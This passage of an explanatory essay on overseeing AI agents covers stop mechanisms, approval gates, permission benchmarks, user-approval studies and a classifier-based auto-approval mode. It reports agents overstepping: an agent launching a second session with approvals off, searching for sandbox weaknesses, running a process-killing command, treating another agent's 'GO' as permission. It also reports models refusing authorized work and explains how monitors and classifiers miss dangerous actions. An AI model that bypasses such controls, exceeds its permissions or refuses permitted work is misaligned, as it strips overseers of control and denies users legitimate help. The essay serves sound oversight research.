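OpenAI paused internal access to the model and added a monitor that reviews the entire sequence of actions for signs that the model is bypassing a limit. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. Rajagopalan and Rao's drift score is also meant to detect departures from the task, but it is only advisory. OpenAI also found that the model retained its instructions less well in long runs, and trained it to retain them better.

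To test the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught "considerably more" misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low severity. It gives no figures for either result and no false alarm rate, though it says it has since tuned the system to interrupt less. "Low severity" seems generous for one of the missed actions, in which the model ran a command that would have killed every process it had permission to kill on its machine. The command did no harm only because it timed out.

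A monitor also protects only the runs it covers, and OpenAI's monitors of agents' reasoning didn't cover the tests behind the Hugging Face attack.

### A stop that the agent can't override

Summer Yue's messages telling her email agent to stop didn't work because they were only more text for the model to interpret. A reliable stop has to be in the harness, which can block any further model calls and tool runs. This works whatever the model outputs, because the model can act only through the harness.

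That is no longer true once the agent has started something that runs separately. Anthropic's budget limit handles the most obvious case. When spending reaches the limit, the harness starts no new subagents and stops any still running in the background.

An agent with access to a command line can also start programs that the harness doesn't track. In one of the actions that OpenAI's new safeguards missed, the model launched a second Codex session from the command line, using a setting that turns off approval requests. Such a session has its own loop, so a stop or budget that covers only the first session might leave it running, along with any jobs the agent has scheduled for later. A complete stop therefore requires shutting down everything in the agent's environment and revoking its credentials.

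The agent must also be unable to change the limit or disable whatever enforces it. If a monitor runs under the agent's account, a command that kills every process the agent is allowed to kill would also kill the monitor, even if the agent only meant to clear some stuck searches. Running the monitor under a separate account or on another machine avoids this.

### Short runs can also leave their task

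Even a perfect stopping mechanism limits only a run's length and cost. A sales agent with a ten-turn limit could total the sales on its first turn and email the customers on its second. A turn limit low enough to prevent that would also keep the agent from doing its job.

Shorter runs give an agent fewer chances to overstep, and a time limit might have ended the hour-long search for a weakness in OpenAI's sandbox. But agents still acted out of scope in about one in five AuthorizationBench runs, all of which were short.

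## When should a person approve the next step, and does asking work?

Some steps depend on a question that only the user can answer. If the sales agent's next step is to open the customer accounts, only the manager knows whether the request was meant to cover that. A review gate lets the agent ask, but each question takes some of the manager's attention, so a developer has to choose which steps justify asking. Evidence from 2026 suggests that agents often fail to ask when they should, and that people often approve steps they should refuse.

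### Every action, risky actions or a change of task

The most thorough rule is to ask before every action. Claude Code's manual mode comes fairly close.

Asking only about risky actions takes less of a person's time. Cheng, Cheng and Siu (2026), in *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents*, suggest requiring explicit approval for high-risk or low-confidence actions and supervising the rest less closely. They would also reduce a person's involvement as the agent proves reliable. They illustrate the framework with an email agent but don't evaluate it.

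The harness can also ask only when the task itself changes in a material way. Suppose that the sales agent makes one call to get the sales figures, one to start the second agent, one to read the northern accounts, twelve to send emails and one to write the page. The rules would then work out like this:

| Rule | Requests to the manager | First chance to stop the drift |
|---|---|---|
| Every action | 16 | Before the second agent starts |
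| Risky actions only | 12, one for each email | Before the first email, when the second agent has already read the accounts |
| Material change of task | 2 | Before the second agent starts |

The last rule looks best here only because the table is based on the assumption that something detects both changes of task, first from summarizing sales to investigating customers and then to running a discount campaign.

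Soto (2026), in *When One Task Becomes Another*, argues for this kind of gate. She is concerned with agents that pursue a legitimate goal through workarounds that exceed the authority they have for it. She distinguishes task-lineage failures, in which the run loses its connection to the original task, from scope-identification failures, in which the agent misjudges what the task permits. In Wang and colleagues' inbox test, a summary turned a request for suggestions into a deletion job, which looks like a lineage failure. The sales agent's decision to look through customer accounts looks more like a scope failure, because an agent could make it even with the manager's request still in its context.

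Soto argues that the two failures need different controls, and these examples suggest why. Putting the original request back into the prompt would probably have helped the inbox agent, but it would have done little for the sales agent, which needed a clearer limit.

Her safeguard is external reauthorization, in which the surrounding system determines at each material transition whether the new action is permitted. Without it, the agent's next action depends on its own pursuit of completion. One agent in the Hugging Face attack stopped to wait for permission, but then accepted another agent's "GO" as permission.

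A material change is hard to define precisely enough for code to detect. Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn't give an AI agent unlimited authority* (2026) shows how this could work for a narrow request. An employee asks an agent to get view access to a dashboard for her. When she confirms, the system records the agent, her account, the dashboard and the single action she has approved. A different dashboard or a higher level of access needs a new confirmation. For riskier requests, the confirmation should include something the agent can't produce, such as a passkey tap, so that it can't approve its own request.

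Code can easily compare an old access request with a new one because each has only a few fields, but a sales summary is harder to break into fields. A harness could instead look for rough signs of a new task, such as a new type of data, a new recipient or the start of another agent. This check would catch both changes in the sales run, but it would also flag the harmless exchange-rate query.

An approval can also go out of date because the agent has changed. Wee's *Agentic AI and the Ship of Theseus* (2026) describes an agent that may place orders of up to £50,000 with approved suppliers. At first, it checks a live register before each order, but an update lets it rely on stored records instead. Months later, it places a £40,000 order with a supplier that is no longer on the register. Its account and spending limit have not changed, but it no longer makes the live check that the original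 approval relied on. Wee proposes that the business list in advance which changes may proceed and which need a new decision. A similar list would help with changes of task.

### Agents ask less when they act

A developer could instead let the agent decide when to ask. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested this on ten models with 156 short scenarios, each with an instruction, some context and one proposed action. The model could act, ask for permission, request a missing fact or refuse. Most scenarios came in pairs that differed in one feature. In one pair, the user asks the agent to clean up generated files, and the proposed action is either to move a thumbnail to the Trash, where it can be recovered for 30 days, or to delete it permanently.

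Three computer science students labelled the scenarios. These are the error rates for four of the ten models, measured against the students' majority view:

| Model | Acted when the students would have stopped | Stopped when the students would have acted |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.2% | 29.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 36.5% | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54.8% | 19.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 58.8% | 25.8% |

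When choosing among all four responses, the models agreed with the students 50.6% to 73.4% of the time. Always asking for permission would have matched the students' choices 47.7% of the time. Each student agreed with the other two on only 74% to 80% of the scenarios.

A high score on this measure doesn't establish that a model understands when to ask. After seeing the benchmark, Pochampally wrote a simple rule that chose a response by looking for certain words. The rule agreed with the students 69.1% of the time, a higher rate than eight of the ten models achieved. But its answer changed between the two cases in only 9 of 48 pairs (19%), while the models responded to the difference in 46% to 71% of pairs.

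The more serious problem appeared when the models had to carry out 48 of the scenarios with simulated tools. They could always ask the user a question, but every model did so less often than when it judged a proposed action. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which had the best agreement score, chose to ask in 47.5% of its judgements but in only 4.2% of the runs with tools. The experiment doesn't explain the drop because the two settings differed in several ways. With tools, for example, the models had to come up with the action themselves, and nothing mentioned permission. Still, the results suggest that a model's answers about hypothetical actions are a poor guide to how often it will stop and ask.

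Serdar and Mertayak's *SteerBench-Work* (2026) tests workplace decisions just before an action takes effect. It pairs cases drawn from public incidents with versions in which holding back would be the mistake. The model has all the information it needs, so the decision depends on whether it is authorized, whether the evidence is settled, how serious the consequences are and whether they are reversible. According to Pochampally, models in this benchmark held back authorized work far more often than they allowed unsafe work.

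DelegationBench suggests the opposite, since nine of the ten models it tested had a higher error rate for acting than for stopping. The choice of scenarios may explain the difference. Cases based on incidents may look alarming even in their harmless versions, and Pochampally cites another benchmark, AgentBoundary, in which models often refused authorized actions that looked risky. Neither result shows how often models are too cautious in general.

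Models did much better with an explicit rule. When a written policy determined whether to ask, the three models Pochampally tested reached a balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on cases where they should act and cases where they should ask) of at least 97.3%. All six errors were unnecessary questions. An instruction such as "ask before opening customer accounts" is therefore likely to work much better than "ask when appropriate".

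The question also has to be clear. Pochampally's harness answered each question from an agent with "Yes, go ahead with that action." The agent acted after 117 of 120 simple requests for permission, but after only a third of its questions about timing, because "yes" doesn't tell it whether to act now or tomorrow.

### A separate model that can ask

If agents don't reliably stop themselves, a separate guard model can decide when they should stop. Most guards label an action safe or unsafe, which leaves no label for an action that is fine only if the user wants it. In *Safety Sentry*, Chen, Hu and Wang (2026) trained a small model with four billion parameters to choose between executing an action, asking the user and refusing.

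The researchers ran agents on nine working business applications, including a chat system, a password manager and a set of health records, all filled with invented data. They combined these runs with existing benchmarks to get 9,203 steps. Two language models labelled each step, and the researchers settled disagreements and checked the whole test set.

The guard assigns a probability to each choice. If refusing is the most probable, it refuses. Otherwise it compares the probabilities of executing (p_E) and asking (p_A):

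q = p_E / (p_E + p_A).

It executes the action if q is at least a threshold τ, and otherwise asks. Raising τ makes it ask more often and doesn't require retraining the model. No value of τ can turn a refusal into an approval. The value that minimized the sum of the two errors was 0.78 for the password manager and 0.38 for a customer-support ticketing system.

| Model | Correct overall | Asked when it should have executed | Executed when it should have asked |
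|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Sentry | 91.0% | 5.1% | 5.0% |
| Same model before training | 52.0% | 23.0% | 47.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 72.7% | 13.5% | 14.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 69.8% | 8.3% | 27.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 59.6% | 3.7% | 57.8% |

Safety Sentry had an advantage because it was trained on the labelling conventions used in the test, while the other models received only a prompt. On an email service not included in its training, its accuracy fell to 85.4%, compared with 80.8% for Claude Opus 4.7. These percentages are consistent with a test of 198 steps, which would make its lead nine steps. On the same service, it also asked for approval on 16.5% of the actions it should have executed without asking.

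Even the 5.1% rate could produce many unnecessary questions. Asking was the right choice for 34% of the steps in the test set, which is probably far more than in ordinary use. If only 10 steps in 1,000 needed a question, the same error rates would produce questions for nearly all of those 10 and for roughly 50 of the 990 safe steps, so about five out of six questions would be unnecessary. At the email service's rate, there would be about 163 unnecessary questions.

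When to ask also depends on the user. Chen and colleagues gave the guard short user profiles, such as one describing a cautious user who wanted to confirm anything irreversible. On cases where the profile changed the correct answer, Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy fell from 72.5% without the profile to 56.5% with it. Safety Sentry's accuracy barely changed (88.4% without and 87.0% with), though it had been trained on profiles of this kind.

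### What people approve

Asking for approval at the right moment helps only if the person refuses the actions they should refuse. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people in the United States, none of whom worked in the software industry, supervise an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and errands. The agent proposed 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary for the assigned tasks and 7 were overreach, such as reading private messages or posting publicly that the user was travelling.

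One group approved or refused every action. For another, a model reviewed the actions first and passed 10 of them to the user, including all 7 cases of overreach. The remaining participants set their own policy beforehand by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information.

| | Approved every action | Model reviewed first | Wrote their own rules |
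|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Requests for overreach that people approved | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Overreach blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Average time spent, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

People who wrote their own rules blocked the least overreach. After adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less than those asked to approve each action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than the group with a model reviewer, but this difference was no longer statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons.

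Participants mostly put off the decision by choosing "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group, people approved 133 when the agent asked, and the other 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. For private information, "never" would have blocked two cases of overreach and nothing that the tasks required, but 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask". They couldn't have known that outcome in advance, and "never" rules elsewhere blocked 11 necessary actions.

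The study doesn't explain why this group approved so much. Perhaps writing a rule made people feel they had already dealt with the risk. The comparison of approval rates is uneven, because anyone who chose "never" for a category received no requests about it. This imbalance can't explain the whole result, though, since the share of overreach blocked covers all seven actions for every participant.

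The group with the model reviewer is better evidence on where to place gates, because the gate was in the right place every time and people still approved nearly half of the overreach. They handled about half as many requests as the group that had to approve everything, but did no better.

One objection is that an action isn't overreach once the user has approved it, which is fair for some of the actions. Between 84% and 100% of the people asked let the agent call the airport to confirm the flight, which seems harmless. Excluding that call, the approval rates were 32%, 40% and 61%. But some approvals contradicted what the same people had said earlier. In the group that wrote rules, participants approved 24 of the 56 requests that matched an example for which they had answered "never" before the simulated day began.

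Yan notes that participants had nothing real at stake, and people might be more careful with their own bank accounts. Participants in all three groups reported having a lot of control, so users' confidence in a permission system is weak evidence of how well it protects them.

### Approval fatigue

A person can read eighteen requests, but a coding agent can produce hundreds. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests. Most requests are probably for safe commands, so users could approve this many even if they read each one.

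An experiment with 1,053 paid testers provides stronger evidence. The researchers changed the text of one permission request partway through each tester's coding session to show a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were in a study but not what it was measuring. Only 143 (13.6%) refused the request. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests.

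This is good evidence of fatigue, but fatigue explains only part of the problem, because about 83% of testers approved the dangerous command even early in a session. Cutting the number of requests might bring the refusal rate closer to 17%, which would still be poor. Developers at work may well do better, since the testers weren't working on their own code and had little to lose.

Many users turn off some or all approval requests. Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. Among people who use Claude Code from the command line, 43% have a rule that always allows a programming language such as Python to run, which in practice allows almost anything. Under such a rule, one approval also covers commands the model hasn't yet written.

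Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual requests. They may reject a plan because they want a different design, so the two figures don't measure the same kind of vigilance. But the difference suggests that people engage when they are asked about the direction of the work, as they would be at an approval gate for material changes of task. Such a gate would also partly address Huang's complaint that people approve operations without approving the outcome.

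### Letting a classifier approve

Auto mode replaces most permission requests with a classifier, a model that allows or blocks each action. Anthropic made it the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans from 14 August 2026, and said in October that most of its other Claude apps on those plans would follow.

According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026), some actions skip the classifier, including reading and searching files and editing files inside the project. Shell commands, web requests, connections to outside services and requests to start new agents all go to the classifier. If the sales agent's customer accounts were ordinary files, the second agent could read them without any check.

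The classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The harness removes the agent's explanations because they could influence the classifier's decision, and tool results because they might contain planted instructions. The classifier is told to treat everything the agent chooses for itself as unauthorized until the user says otherwise. For example, a request to "clean up my branches" doesn't authorize deleting a batch of them.

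The classifier first makes a quick decision and leans towards blocking. If it would block the action, it looks again and reasons about the case before deciding. Anthropic tested both stages:

| Test | Error measured | Quick decision only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 tool calls by Anthropic employees | Harmless action blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real cases of an agent going too far | Dangerous action allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
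| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | Dangerous action allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second look removes most of the false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. The 17% figure is the most relevant to agents that leave their task, but it is based on only 52 cases, and its 95% confidence interval is roughly 9% to 30%.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. In one case, a user had said "Clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change), and the classifier took this as approval for a force-push, which can overwrite a project's shared history. In other cases, the classifier treated the user's earlier approval of a similar action as approval for the new one.

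Auto mode also checks handovers between agents, which is where the sales run first went wrong. The first agent's instruction looks like a user's message to the second agent, so a classifier that saw only the second agent's run would classify the task as fully authorized. The harness runs the classifier on the instruction before the second agent starts, while the first agent's context still shows that the user never asked for it. When the second agent finishes, the classifier reviews everything that agent did and can add a warning to the results, but it doesn't withhold them.

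After a block, the agent gets the reason and an instruction to find a safer route without trying to work around the block. After three blocks in a row or 20 in total in a session, the harness escalates to the user, or ends the run if no user is available.

Later figures are better but harder to interpret. In the experiment with paid testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked an earlier version of auto mode with artificial cases, and the classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Neither test used real cases of overeager agents, so these results don't replace the earlier 17% figure.

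Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that about 10% of one customer's sessions since mid-May included a block, and presents this as evidence that the classifier is useful. But false positives alone could produce that figure. If the classifier wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions, a session with 26 harmless actions has a 1 − 0.996^26 ≈ 10% chance of at least one block.

### Does automatic approval remove the oversight?

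The case for automatic approval rests largely on the paid testers. Anthropic's totals give the following breakdown of the 1,053 dangerous commands:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 |

The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode missed. Adding their review as a second check would have raised the share of commands blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%. If ordinary users review approval requests the same way, removing those requests loses very little protection.

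Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. This is weaker evidence, because users weren't randomly assigned to a mode and another model graded the harm. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result, since auto mode makes long unattended runs more practical.

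The best argument against automatic approval is that the user has information the classifier lacks. A model can recognize from the command alone that a force-push is dangerous, but it can only infer whether "clean up" was meant to include one, which the person who wrote the request knows. The testers couldn't draw on such knowledge because the dangerous command was unrelated to anything they wanted, so the experiment measured only how well people spot danger. The classifier is known to be weak at judging consent, which is where a user who reads the question should do best.

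Anthropic describes auto mode as "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action, and recommends that people keep reviewing high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

The evidence favours using a classifier for routine commands and a person for changes in what the agent is trying to do. A request to approve such a change should include the user's original words, the new step and what it would lead to, because "Run this database query?" gives the manager no reason to think about customers. Some decisions are better made in advance. If the manager already knows the agent should never email customers, a firm rule avoids the problem seen in Yan's study, where people put off the decision and then said yes.

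None of these studies tested asking for approval when the task changes, so the benefit of doing so is still a guess. People might approve a new task as readily as a new command. Yan's participants received plain descriptions of the agent's proposed actions and still approved many that their tasks didn't include.

A gate also needs someone to answer it. If an overnight run reaches a material change, it may wait until the user wakes up, and users will be tempted to turn off a gate that loses them a night's work. The harness can limit the delay by pausing only the work that depends on the answer. The sales agent could finish the page without the customer accounts and leave the question about lost customers for the manager to answer in the morning.
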